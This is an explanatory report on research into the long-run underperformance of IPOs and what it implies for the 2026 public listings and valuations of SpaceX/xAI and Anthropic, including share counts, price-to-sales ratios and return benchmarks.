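# What research on IPO underperformance implies for the valuations of frontier AI companies

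## How frontier AI companies raise money and get a price

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. On average, people who bought shares just after an IPO earned less over the next several years than the stock market did. This matters for artificial intelligence because two leading developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on November 19. Each was worth more than a trillion dollars on its first day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is preparing to go public too.

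A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. Training such a model uses very large numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months, and answering customers' requests uses more. The industry calls this capacity "compute", and developers sign contracts for it years before they use it.

### Why the companies need outside money

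Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and compute commitments of $895.4 billion. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's pace. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but it made a loss in the third because it rented $5 billion of extra compute at short notice.

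Anthropic has used little of the cash it has raised, though. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's IPO filing shows that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its operations and investment together brought in cash in the first half of the year. It will need more money as its compute contracts come due. With the roughly $118 billion, before fees, from its November share sales, Anthropic has about $249 billion, a little over a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest will have to come from customers or investors.

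One way frontier AI companies raise money is through a private round, in which a company sells new shares to a small group of investors at a negotiated price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI reported in March that it was heading toward a valuation of $852 billion after a $122 billion round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

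A bond is a loan that investors can trade among themselves. The borrower must pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates however its business is doing, so lenders prefer companies with steady profits, and a young developer can usually borrow only part of what it wants. Convertible notes start as debt and can turn into shares. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Mowshowitz attributes a still larger paper loss in the first half of the year to the same cause. As Anthropic's shares gained value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a cost.

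A listed company can sell more shares whenever buyers will take them. Alphabet, Google's parent, set out to raise $30 billion this way, half in ordinary shares and half in securities tied to preferred stock that later converts. The Miami Herald reported that Alphabet also planned a $40 billion "at-the-market" program, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the open market. A higher share price lets a company raise the same money while giving up less ownership. This matters most to an equity-dependent company, one that must sell shares to carry out its investment plans.

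### From filing to first trade

A company begins an American IPO with Form S-1, which describes its business, accounts and risks for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The company may first submit a draft privately, as Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done. It must then publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors (Negi 2026, *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table*). Anthropic published its filing on October 26 and began investor meetings 15 days later, on November 10. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had blanks for the price and number of shares.

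The company then proposes a price range, which isn't binding but gives fund managers a figure to react to. On November 10, during a sell-off in AI stocks, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, noted that even the top of the range was well short of the $2 trillion valuation that some had floated a few weeks earlier.

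Investor meetings, known as the roadshow, come next. The banks running the sale ask funds how many shares they would buy and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. The book is a rough demand curve, since it shows how many shares investors say they want at each price. It is only rough because orders are not binding, and funds that expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for too much. The company and its banks use the book to set the offer price, and the banks then decide who gets shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20% for retail investors, meaning private individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

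Demand was strong enough that on November 18 Anthropic set the offer price at $83, $5 above the top of the range, and increased the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which allowed the sale to go ahead. The sale totaled $81.3 billion, more than the roughly $75 billion SpaceX raised in the previous record IPO.

Anthropic had also given its banks a 30-day option on another 147 million shares at the offer price, 15% on top of the original number. Banks normally sell these extra shares at the start, which leaves them owing shares they do not yet have. If the price falls, they buy the missing shares in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option. Anthropic's banks used all of it, which raised the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, for 1,127,000,000 shares (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6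 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, who sold only 23.6 million shares. Separately, seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) paid $26.0 billion for 313 million non-voting shares at the same $83.

Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. An exchange collects buy and sell orders for a new share and sets the opening price where the most shares would change hands. For Anthropic that price was $111.50, about 34% above the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17.

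The first-day return, from offer price to first close, was therefore 17%. It went to the investors who had received shares in the IPO. Anyone who bought at the opening price was down 13% by the end of the day. Anthropic and the selling shareholders would have raised $16.0 billion more if they had sold all 1,127 million shares at the closing price of $97.17 instead of the offer price of $83, though it is impossible to know whether the market would have absorbed that many shares at the higher price. Studies of how new shares perform later usually measure returns from the first close, because ordinary buyers cannot count on getting the offer price.

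Most of the remaining shareholders have to wait to sell because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a set time after the IPO. According to Negi, lock-ups usually last 90 to 180 days, and some companies release shares in stages. For Anthropic, a 180-day lock-up starting at pricing would end in mid-May 2027.

### One closing price, two market values

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Reports agreed that Anthropic closed its first day of public trading at $97.17 a share, but they gave different market values because they counted different shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion, while ABC News gave roughly $1.75 trillion.

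Anthropic's basic market value, which counts only shares that already exist, is $1.30 trillion at $97.17 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Terms for $64.35 Billion Gross Offering* (2026) reports that the November 10 version of the prospectus listed 13,086,672,593 shares after the deal. Anthropic then sold 302 million more new shares than that version assumed, which brings the count to about 13.39 billion. It is unclear whether the original count included the partners' 313 million shares, but adding them would give $1.33 trillion, which still rounds to $1.3 trillion.

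Only Anthropic's Class A shares, which the public bought, and Class N shares, which the partners hold, belong in the sum. These two classes have the same claim on the company's profits, while the others carry votes but no economic rights. One of the others is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, held by a company that the founders own. Another lets an independent trust choose a majority of the board.

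The fully diluted market value also counts shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. Anthropic's employees hold options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) on 1.77 billion shares. They also hold about 1.07 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once conditions such as length of service are met. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives a total of 15.9 billion shares with these included. The later increase in the offering brings the total to 16.2 billion, worth $1.58 trillion at the close.

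That is still short of $1.75 trillion, which at $97.17 a share implies 18.0 billion shares. The same count also gives ABC News' figure of $2.01 trillion at the opening price and the $1.5 trillion at the offer price that Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) took from Axios. The reporters seem to have used the same count, but none of them itemized it. The missing 1.8 billion might be shares reserved for future staff awards, but that is a guess.

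| Shares counted | Number | Market value at $97.17 | Free float | Price-to-sales ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in issue (basic) | 13.4 billion | $1.30 trillion | 8.4% | 37 |
| Plus employees' options and stock units | 16.2 billion | $1.58 trillion | 6.9% | 45 |
| Count implied by the $1.75 trillion reports | 18.0 billion | $1.75 trillion | 6.3% | 50 |

Anthropic's basic value of $1.30 trillion is the one to compare with Apple's or Microsoft's, because news reports usually give the basic value for those companies. The $1.75 trillion value is a closer match for May's $965 billion, because private rounds usually count options and stock units. On that basis Anthropic's value rose 81% in six months, though some of the rise is new cash in its accounts. Counting every option and stock unit also overstates the dilution somewhat, because employees have to pay to exercise their options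 and the company can use that money to buy back shares.

Free float is the fraction of a company's shares that can be traded. Right after the IPO, it consisted of the 1,127 million shares sold to the public, or 8.4% of the shares in issue and 6.3% of the larger count. On the 980 million shares first announced, it would have been 7.4% and 5.4%. Trading in about one-twelfth of the existing shares therefore set the value of all of them. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google together stood to own more than a quarter of the company.

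The price-to-sales ratio is market value divided by revenue over the last twelve months. For Anthropic, that revenue has to be added up from quarterly figures, some of them estimates. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and Mowshowitz reports 45% growth for that quarter, which puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion. Negi gives annualized revenue of roughly $9 billion in January and $47 billion in May, and a constant monthly growth rate between the two would put the first quarter at about $4 billion. Judging by the January rate, the last quarter of 2025 was probably around $2 billion. The total is about $35 billion, so the ratio is 37 on the basic value or 50 on the $1.75 trillion figure. Using four times third-quarter revenue instead lowers the ratios to 19 and 26. When sales grow this fast, the choice of revenue figure changes the ratio more than the choice of share count does.

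### Who is listed, and the question for the rest

As of early December 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX both trade publicly. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February, was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in June and about $1.95 trillion when Anthropic listed. Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has been public since 2004. Microsoft and Meta also train their own models and have long been public. OpenAI is still private, but it has filed a confidential S-1, according to PitchBook (2026), and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that its IPO was now expected in 2027. Of these companies, only Anthropic has a share price that values an AI developer on its own. SpaceX's share price also reflects its rockets and satellites, and Alphabet's largely reflects its advertising business, so neither xAI nor Google DeepMind has a separate market price.

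The research on IPOs raises three questions about these prices. The first is whether they reflect investor sentiment, meaning optimism that the available evidence does not justify. The second is whether the companies and their bankers sold shares when they thought the price was high, which is called issuer timing. The third is whether buyers should expect underperformance, meaning a return below that of the market or of similar older companies. The answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, a company may sell shares when it thinks the price is high, and those shares may still beat the market if the business grows faster than even the optimists expected.

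A large fall in AI companies' valuations would also affect people who own no AI shares. Developers have promised to buy far more compute than they can pay for today, and they are counting on selling shares or borrowing to cover part of the difference. If that money became scarce or expensive, they would have to cut spending, possibly on data centers or safety research. Some of their rivals have large profits from other businesses and would be under less pressure to cut.

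## What new issues have returned, and how firm the finding is

The returns on earlier IPOs are some guide to whether buyers of Anthropic or SpaceX shares should expect underperformance. Researchers have good records of these returns for American companies, but they still disagree about what to compare them with and whether a shortfall means that anyone could have predicted it.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, supplied much of the evidence. In *The Long-run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), he followed 1,526 American companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. He paired each with a listed company of similar size in the same industry and compared their returns from the new company's first closing price to the third anniversary of its listing. The new companies returned 34.5% on average and the matched ones 61.9%. Companies that went public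 in the years with the most IPOs did worst.

Loughran and Ritter (1995), in *The New Issues Puzzle*, then looked at companies that sold shares between 1970 and 1990. Over the next five years, investors earned about 5% a year in IPOs and about 7% a year in listed companies that sold more shares. To have the same amount after five years, an investor would have needed to put 44% more money into the companies that sold shares than into companies of the same size that did not. The companies that sold shares therefore fell short by roughly 7% a year.

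### Measuring the shortfall

The usual measure is the buy-and-hold abnormal return, or BHAR. Take a share held for T months with monthly returns r₁ to r_T, and a benchmark with returns b₁ to b_T over the same months. Then

BHAR = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_T) − (1 + b₁)(1 + b₂)…(1 + b_T)

Each product is what one dollar grows to, so the BHAR is the extra money per dollar from holding the share instead of the benchmark. The result is called the market-adjusted return if the benchmark is the whole stock market, and the style-adjusted return if it is an older listed company of similar size and book-to-market ratio. That ratio is the accounting value of shareholders' stake divided by its market value, and it is low for companies whose price depends mostly on expected growth.

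Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, calculated three-year returns for 9,181 American IPOs from 1980 to 2023, using prices through the end of 2024. Measured from the first closing price, the shares returned 19.4% on average, while the market returned 39.6% over the same periods. The average market-adjusted return was therefore −20.2 percentage points, and the average style-adjusted return was −8.8 points.

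The 20.2-point gap in returns left IPO buyers with 14.5% less money than market investors, not 20.2% less. A dollar in the average IPO became $1.194, while a dollar in the market became $1.396. The ratio of the two, called the wealth relative, is 1.194/1.396 = 0.855. The average holding period was 2.8 years, because some companies left the exchange early and the latest ones had not reached their third anniversary. Over that period, the shortfall was about 5.4% a year, since 0.855^(1/2.8) = 0.946.

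Returns depend heavily on the starting price. Measured from the offer price, the same shares returned 36.5%, about 3 points behind the market and 8.4 points ahead of the style-matched companies. Most investors could not have earned that return, because they tend to get few shares in popular offerings and many in unpopular ones.

Ritter defines IPOs narrowly, leaving out banks, property trusts, American depositary receipts, and anything priced below $5 a share. In a companion file, also called *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2025) counted 72 IPOs in 2024, while broader tallies reached at least 221. These exclusions do not seem to create the shortfall. When he added the 105 offerings priced below $5 to his IPOs from 2001 to 2023, the average market-adjusted return fell from −13.6 to −16.8 percentage points.

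Ritter also excludes special purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that list first and then take a private business public by merging with it. Huang, Ritter and Zhang (2024), in *Going Public with IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, found that companies that listed through such mergers between 2017 and 2022 lost an average of 61.0% over three years, compared with 8.2% for ordinary IPOs.

### Good years, bad years and a few big winners

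The overall average combines very different periods. The table shows Ritter's average three-year returns for IPOs, measured from the first close and grouped by listing date.

| Listing date | Number of IPOs | First-day return | Three-year return | Market-adjusted (points) | Style-adjusted (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–1989 | 2,047 | 7.2% | 22.5% | −22.6 | +2.2 |
| 1990–1998 | 3,616 | 14.8% | 39.7% | −21.0 | −0.2 |
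| 1999–2000 | 856 | 64.6% | −53.1% | −31.8 | −58.9 |
| 2001–2010 | 1,010 | 11.6% | 17.1% | +2.2 | −7.6 |
| 2011–2023 | 1,652 | 23.3% | 9.9% | −23.2 | −15.9 |
| of which 2020–2021 | 476 | 35.4% | −48.8% | −72.1 | −52.9 |
| All years | 9,181 | 18.9% | 19.4% | −20.2 | −8.8 |

People who bought IPOs at the first closing price in 1999 and 2000, at the peak of the internet boom, lost more than half their money in three years. The market fell about 21% over the same periods, so the market-adjusted return understates their loss. The older companies that Ritter matched with these IPOs gained about 6%. IPOs from 2020 and 2021 lost nearly half their value while the market gained about 23%.

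By contrast, IPOs from 2016, 2017 and 2018 beat the market by 22 to 30 percentage points and the matched companies by 27 to 56. The average IPO from 2001 to 2010 also did slightly better than the market.

The shortfall usually comes early in a company's public life. Compared with older companies of the same size, the IPOs in Ritter's data trailed by 5.6 points in the first year, 7.9 in the second and 3.4 in the third, led by 1.7 in the fourth, and trailed by 2.4 in the fifth. Almost all of the first-year gap opened in the second six months. Since 2000 the gap has opened sooner, reaching 9.3 points in the first six months.

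Individual returns vary far more than the averages do. Of 8,883 companies that went public between 1975 and 2020, 59% were below their first closing price three years later, and 37.5% had lost more than half. The average return was still +23.7% because some companies rose so much, including 161 (1.8%) that gained more than 500%. Of those, 39 gained more than 1,000%.

A few winners can greatly raise the average return of a group of IPOs. Ritter's data include 467 IPOs of companies whose private backers had financed expansion through acquisitions or physical assets. Their average three-year return was 43.0%, but it would have been about 22% without six companies, led by a frozen-yogurt chain named This Can't Be Yogurt, which rose 4,077% after its 1984 IPO. The typical IPO therefore returned much less than the average, and an average that depends on rare winners is imprecise.

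### IPOs or small growth companies?

In a survey of research on how companies sell shares, Ritter (2003) listed long-run underperformance as an established pattern but added that "this is contentious". Part of the dispute is whether going public has anything to do with the underperformance.

*Myth or Reality? The Long-Run Underperformance of Initial Public Offerings* (Brav and Gompers, 1997) compared 934 venture-backed IPOs with a larger group that had no venture backing. The venture-backed companies did not significantly underperform, but the smallest companies without venture backing did. The paper also found that companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio that had not issued shares did as badly as the IPOs. Brav and Gompers concluded that small companies with high prices relative to book value had poor returns, whether or not they had just listed.

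One reply is that the comparison group may include companies that recently went public themselves, which shrinks the measured gap. Suppose recent issuers trail everybody else by 8 points and make up a quarter of the benchmark. They pull the benchmark down by 2 points, so the measured gap is only 6. *Uniformly Least Powerful Tests of Market Efficiency* (2005), an update of an article that Loughran and Ritter published in 2000, recommends dropping every company listed for less than five years, as well as those known to have sold shares in that time. The five-year rule also removes about 200 new listings a year that do not appear in the usual IPO databases. These companies tend to be small and do very badly, and many are converted savings banks or companies coming out of bankruptcy. According to the update, this screening is a major reason why Loughran and Ritter's 1995 study found more underperformance.

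Ritter's updated style-adjusted returns use such a cleaned benchmark, and the IPOs still trail it by 8.8 points. That is less than half the gap with the market, so Brav and Gompers were right that much of the shortfall comes from the type of company that lists.

Later data do not consistently support their finding on venture capital. Ritter's tables are consistent with it for 1990 to 1998, when venture-backed IPOs trailed the market by 1.1 points and the others by 31.7. In 1999 and 2000, venture-backed IPOs did worse, trailing by 40.5 points while the others trailed by 17.9. From 2001 to 2023 the two groups were almost level, at −13.7 and −13.4. The gap between small and large companies has held up much better. Huang and colleagues estimate it at about 30% over three years.

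An investor choosing between a new issue and an index fund has little reason to care whether a poor return came from listing or from being a small growth company. The cause matters more in a forecast for a company as large as Anthropic, because a shortfall caused by small size would not apply to it.

### Weighting and method

Eugene Fama argued in *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1998) that many long-run patterns in share returns, including IPO underperformance, shrink or vanish after reasonable changes in method. Fama is the economist most closely associated with the idea that share prices already reflect available information.

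One of his concerns is compounding. If a benchmark overstates the normal return on a type of share by 0.2% a month, the error grows to about 7.5% in three years, nearly as large as Ritter's whole style-adjusted shortfall. Another is that companies that list around the same time tend to rise and fall together. Ritter's 9,181 IPOs therefore amount to far fewer independent observations, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

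The results also depend on how the IPOs are weighted. An average that counts every IPO equally measures what happens to a typical new company, which is usually small, while an average weighted by market value measures what happened to investors' money. The two can differ a lot, and the choice is unusually important for AI companies because of their size. The 9,253 IPOs in Ritter's count for 1980 to 2024 were worth $7.7 trillion in total at their first closes, without adjusting for inflation. SpaceX and Anthropic together were worth about $3.4 trillion at theirs. Adding them would hardly move an equally weighted average, but they would make up almost a third of a value-weighted one.

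Fama preferred to measure returns month by month. In this calendar-time method, a researcher builds a portfolio that holds every company that listed in, say, the previous three years, and updates it each month. The portfolio's monthly returns then go into a regression:

portfolio return − safe interest rate = α + β(market return − safe interest rate) + s·SMB + h·HML + error

SMB is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones, and HML is the return on companies with high book-to-market ratios minus the return on those with low ones. The intercept, α, is the monthly return that the other terms do not account for, so a negative α means underperformance. The regression weights each month equally, regardless of how many recent IPOs there are.

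Loughran and Ritter objected in their 2000 article that weighting every month equally can understate buyers' losses if companies sell more shares when prices are too high. Suppose 100 companies list in one year at fair prices and 300 list in the next at prices so high that they later trail by 10%. The average IPO trails by 7.5%, but the average of the two years is only 5%.

Hoechle, Karthaus and Schmid tested the adjustment for company type on IPOs from 1975 to 2014, in a study summarized in Advisor Perspectives' *The Dismal Track Record of IPOs* (2022). They added a fourth term to the regression for momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising. The four terms explained the shortfall over three to five years, but not the shortfall in the first two. Underperformance peaked at 2.4% a quarter one year after listing, totaled more than 10% over the first year, and became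 statistically insignificant after the second. This fits the early shortfall in Ritter's data and suggests that the three-to-five-year window in the older studies combines a weak early period with a fairly ordinary later one.

Gompers and Lerner (2001), in *The Really Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, studied 3,661 IPOs from 1935 to 1972, before Ritter's first sample began. Buy-and-hold returns gave some evidence of underperformance, but the underperformance disappeared when they added up the monthly differences from the benchmark instead of compounding them. In calendar time the IPOs did as well as the market, and the regression intercepts were statistically indistinguishable from zero. British results also seem to depend on the choice between the two methods, according to *UK IPOs*, which found that the shortfall came mostly from smaller companies.

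Gompers and Lerner's result makes it hard to treat underperformance as a permanent feature of stock markets, and IPO investors in the decades after 1970 may just have been unlucky. A share that either gains or loses half its value in each of two periods, with equal odds, has four equally likely results: +125%, −25%, −25% and −75%. The average is zero, but three of the four are losses. If a sample contains fewer big winners than investors could reasonably have expected, it will show underperformance even though nobody overpaid.

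Ang, Gu and Hochberg (2007), in *Is IPO Underperformance a Peso Problem?*, tested this explanation with a model in which IPOs could turn out to be outstanding, ordinary or poor, and investors expected no underperformance on average. They found that chance alone was extremely unlikely to produce a shortfall as large as the one after 1970.

### Pseudo market timing

A shortfall can also arise by chance. Schultz (2003), in *Pseudo Market Timing and the Long‐Run Underperformance of IPOs*, showed that if more companies sell shares when prices are higher, researchers looking back will usually find underperformance, even if nobody can predict returns.

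Suppose that in each of two periods, new issues beat the market by 10% or trail it by 10%, with equal odds. At the start, 100 companies list. Another 300 list after the first period if new issues beat the market, and none list if they trailed it. A researcher measures each company's return over the period right after it lists.

| What happens | IPOs at the start | IPOs after the first period | Average return per IPO |
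| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise, then rise | 100 | 300 | +10% |
| Rise, then fall | 100 | 300 | −5% |
| Fall, then rise | 100 | 0 | −10% |
| Fall, then fall | 100 | 0 | −10% |

In the second row, 100 companies gained 10% and 300 lost 10%, for an average return of −5%. The four outcomes are equally likely, so the researcher should expect an average return of (10 − 5 − 10 − 10)/4 = −3.75% and has a three in four chance of finding underperformance.

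No investor could have profited from this. Across the four outcomes, 500 IPOs gain 10% and 500 lose 10%. An investor who put the same sum into new issues in each period, and held the market when there were none, would also break even on average. The bias arises because the number of listings depends on past returns. Many companies list after a rise and are exposed to the next fall, but listings stop after a fall, so no later gains can offset the early losses.

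Schultz ran simulations based on data from 1973 to 1997, with the expected abnormal return set to zero. The median result was still significant underperformance when he measured returns from each company's listing date. Calendar-time returns solved the problem because they give each period the same weight, however many new issues it contains.

Dahlquist and de Jong (2008) concluded in *Pseudo market timing* that this bias is unlikely to explain the long-run underperformance of companies that sell shares. One reason to doubt the explanation is that the bias shrinks as the record grows. In the example above, pooling the IPOs from two successive episodes changes the expected average from −3.75% to −1.9%. Ritter's data cover more than forty years and several booms and busts.

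In Ritter's data for 1980 to 2021, the last year with complete three-year returns, the average IPO trailed the market by 19.8 percentage points and its style-matched company by 8.1. As a rough check, giving each year equal weight reduces these gaps to 10.6 and 5.1 points, each with a standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves an average) of about 4 points. The gap with the market is therefore about two and a half standard errors from zero, while the gap with similar companies is only a little over one. The true uncertainty is larger because the three-year windows of neighboring years overlap.

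About half of the gap with the market disappears when years with many IPOs no longer count for more than other years. Schultz's pseudo market timing would produce this drop, but so would companies rushing to sell overpriced shares, as Loughran and Ritter argue in their objection, and the averages alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The remaining half is harder to explain by pseudo market timing.

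### How much depends on a few hot years

The gap with the market is the more robust of the two results. It appears in the 1980s, the 1990s and the years since 2011, and IPOs from only 13 of the 42 years from 1980 to 2021 beat the market on average. The gap with similar older companies is much less consistent. In the table of averages above, it is close to zero for the 5,663 companies that listed between 1980 and 1998.

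Nearly all the underperformance that size and book-to-market ratio don't explain comes from five years: 1999, 2000, 2020, 2021 and 2022. These were the only years in Ritter's data when first-day returns averaged more than 30%. Their 1,370 IPOs, about 15% of the total, trailed style-matched companies by an average of 57 percentage points. The other 7,811 IPOs trailed theirs by about 0.3 points, although they were still roughly 16 points behind the market.

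Ritter reported in 1991 that companies that went public in high-volume years did worst, but in the longer record, unusually high first-day returns have been the better warning sign. The busiest year in the data was 1996, with 677 IPOs and an average first-day return of 17.2%. Those companies trailed the market by 56.8 percentage points over three years, but they beat similar older companies by 7.0 points.

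A buyer can see a company's first-day return at the first close, and after a few months can see whether other IPOs' returns are high too, so the warning does not depend on hindsight in the way that Schultz's example does. The 30% cutoff does depend on hindsight, since it separates the bad years neatly partly because those years are already known. A somewhat lower cutoff would include years such as 2019, whose IPOs trailed similar companies by only 8.8 points. The five years also come from just two episodes, the internet boom and the boom that began during the pandemic. However many companies listed in them, two hot markets are very little evidence from which to predict a third.

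## Which past IPOs resemble the AI companies

The average IPO since 1980 trailed the market by about 20 percentage points over three years, but half of the companies had sales below $77 million, in 2024 dollars, in the year before they listed. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, and Anthropic had about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Several reasonable comparison groups lead to very different forecasts for either company.

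Ritter has split his data by sales, profit, industry and type of investor. The table shows average three-year returns from the first close for some of these groups. The last two rows, which split companies with large sales by price-to-sales ratio, come from Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, a summary of Ritter's data for 1980 to 2024. The other rows cover 1980 to 2023 unless labeled with different years.

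| Group of IPOs | Number | First-day return | Three-year return | Market-adjusted (points) | AI companies that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales under $100 million | 5,168 | 23.3% | 5.8% | −33.7 | Neither |
| Sales of $100 million or more | 4,013 | 13.4% | 36.9% | −2.8 | Both |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | 9.6% | 32.2% | −1.8 | Both |
| Venture-backed, sales of $100 million or more | 1,029 | 22.7% | 50.7% | +12.2 | Both |
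| Unprofitable technology companies, sales of $100 million or more, without 1999–2000 | 417 | 23.7% | 41.2% | +11.1 | Both |
| Venture-backed technology companies of any size, 1999–2024 | 1,042 | 54.3% | −13.0% | −19.6 | Both |
| Sales of $100 million or more, price below 5 times sales | — | 8.9% | 41.3% | −1.3 | Neither |
| Sales of $100 million or more, price above 40 times sales | — | 93.6% | −44.8% | −58.5 | SpaceX, and nearly Anthropic |

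### Companies with large sales

Companies with sales of at least $100 million nearly kept up with the market, while those with lower sales fell far behind. In Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), Ritter says this is because a company without much commercial success is less likely to be a good investment.

Profit matters much less once sales are large. Among companies with sales above $100 million, the unprofitable ones trailed the market by 2.3 points and the profitable ones by 3.0. Ritter told Fortune (2026) that sales are a far better guide than profit. The losses SpaceX and Anthropic have reported are therefore not much of a warning in themselves.

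Large sales gave some protection even in the internet boom. Ritter's averages with and without 1999 and 2000 imply that the 202 companies with large sales that went public in those two years lost roughly 14% over three years, while the market lost about 20% and the other 654 companies lost about 65%. But the companies with large sales trailed older companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio by roughly 36 points.

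The two groups that beat the market look like the best match for SpaceX and Anthropic. Both companies had venture backing and have reported net losses, and Ritter's definition of technology includes telecommunications and space vehicles as well as software. But the 11.1-point lead of the unprofitable technology companies excludes 1999 and 2000. Applying that figure to 2026 assumes that this year is not a similar boom, and whether it is one is a large part of what a buyer would want to know. According to Ritter, including those two years widens the shortfall for technology IPOs of all sizes from 5.1 points to 12.6.

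The data behind the venture-backed companies' 12.2-point lead include the boom, but much of the lead may come from older listings. Ritter's averages imply that venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1980 and 1998 beat the market by about 11 points. Those that listed from 1999 to 2024 trailed it by 19.6 points. These figures cover companies of every size, and those with large sales may have done better, but the drop is still a reason not to expect a 12-point lead today.

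A group of IPOs can also have a good average return even if many of them do badly. Ritter looked at 3,876 companies with large sales that listed between 1975 and 2020. After three years, 47% were below their first closing price and about a quarter had lost more than half their value. Only 60, or 1.5%, had gained more than 500%. IPOs in general did worse, with 59% down after three years, but an investor who bought shares in just one large company still had almost an even chance of losing money.

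### Prices above 40 times sales

The most expensive companies did worst. Shares of those with large sales and a price above 40 times sales lost 44.8% over three years, trailing the market by 58.5 percentage points.

Two other reports of Ritter's data give a much smaller shortfall. According to Currency News' *Mind the expectation gap* (2026), only 14 of 4,110 large IPOs came to market at more than 40 times sales, and 12 of those 14 trailed the market. The average shortfall was 15.4 points. Charles Schwab gives the same figure, measured from the first close according to its caption.

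The caption is probably wrong. Both reports show cheaper IPOs beating the market, which cannot be true if returns are measured from the first close. Large IPOs as a whole slightly trailed the market from that point, and 14 companies out of 4,110 are far too few to turn a positive average negative. Measured from the offer price, large IPOs beat the market by 13.6 points. The 15.4-point shortfall therefore seems to apply to investors who received shares in the offering. The 14 stocks rose an average of 35.4% on the first day, so people who bought at the first close would have done worse.

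The two groups probably also contain different companies. A company that sells shares at 25 times sales and then doubles on its first day closes at 50 times sales, so sorting by closing price would put it in the most expensive group, but sorting by offer price would not. Carson Group's expensive companies rose an average of 93.6% on their first day, so many of them must have passed 40 times sales only when trading began. There were probably a few dozen at most.

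Many of those companies must have come from hot markets. According to Ritter, 250 technology companies doubled in price on their first day of trading between 1980 and 2025. Of these, 184 listed in 1999 or 2000, and another 19 listed in 2020 or 2021. But most of the companies from the internet boom had too little revenue to count here. The median technology company that listed in 1999 had sales of only about $23 million in 2024 dollars, though it closed its first day at 43 times sales.

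We can roughly estimate how much of the group came from each boom by looking at the market's return. If the expensive companies lost 44.8% and trailed the market by 58.5 points, the market gained 13.7% over the same periods. It fell by about 20% after the average IPO of 1999 and 2000 and gained about 23% after the average IPO of 2020 and 2021. A group drawn only from those four years would match the 13.7% gain if about a fifth of its companies came from the internet boom and the rest from the pandemic boom. If the rest came from ordinary years instead, when the market gained about 40%, a little over two-fifths would have to come from the internet boom. Ordinary years rarely produced first-day returns near 90%, so the pandemic boom probably supplied a large part of the group.

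That makes it hard to separate the effects of a high price and the date. The average IPO of 2020 and 2021 lost 48.8%, about as much as the expensive group did. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of those IPOs were biotechnology and drug companies, most of which had no sales. In the internet boom the price probably mattered more, since companies with large sales lost only about 14% as a group. A high price-to-sales ratio is still a bad sign, but the 58.5 points should not be taken as a forecast for an expensive company in an ordinary year.

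### Where SpaceX and Anthropic fall

SpaceX belongs in the expensive group at both its offer price and its first closing price. Its $2.1 trillion market value at the first close was about 112 times the 2025 revenue in its prospectus, which Carson Group gives as $18.7 billion. Including revenue from the first months of 2026 would change the ratio somewhat, but SpaceX would have needed $52.5 billion of revenue to bring it down to 40. The ratio was already roughly 96 at the offer price, according to Currency News, so SpaceX is also comparable to the 14 companies that started above 40.

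Before the shares traded, Ritter said in Daily Sabah's *SpaceX IPO frenzy masks weak track record of hot market debuts* that most IPOs trail the S&P 500 over the long run, and that those with very high price-to-sales ratios tend to do worst. He told Charles Schwab in August that companies priced above 40 times sales "must get a lot of things right" to justify their prices. Some do, he added, but the group's long-run returns are generally disappointing.

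Anthropic falls just below the threshold. On the basic share count, which Ritter uses, its ratio was 37 at the first close, about 32 at the offer price and 43 at the opening price. If its revenue was $32.5 billion instead of the estimated $35 billion, the ratio at the close was 40.

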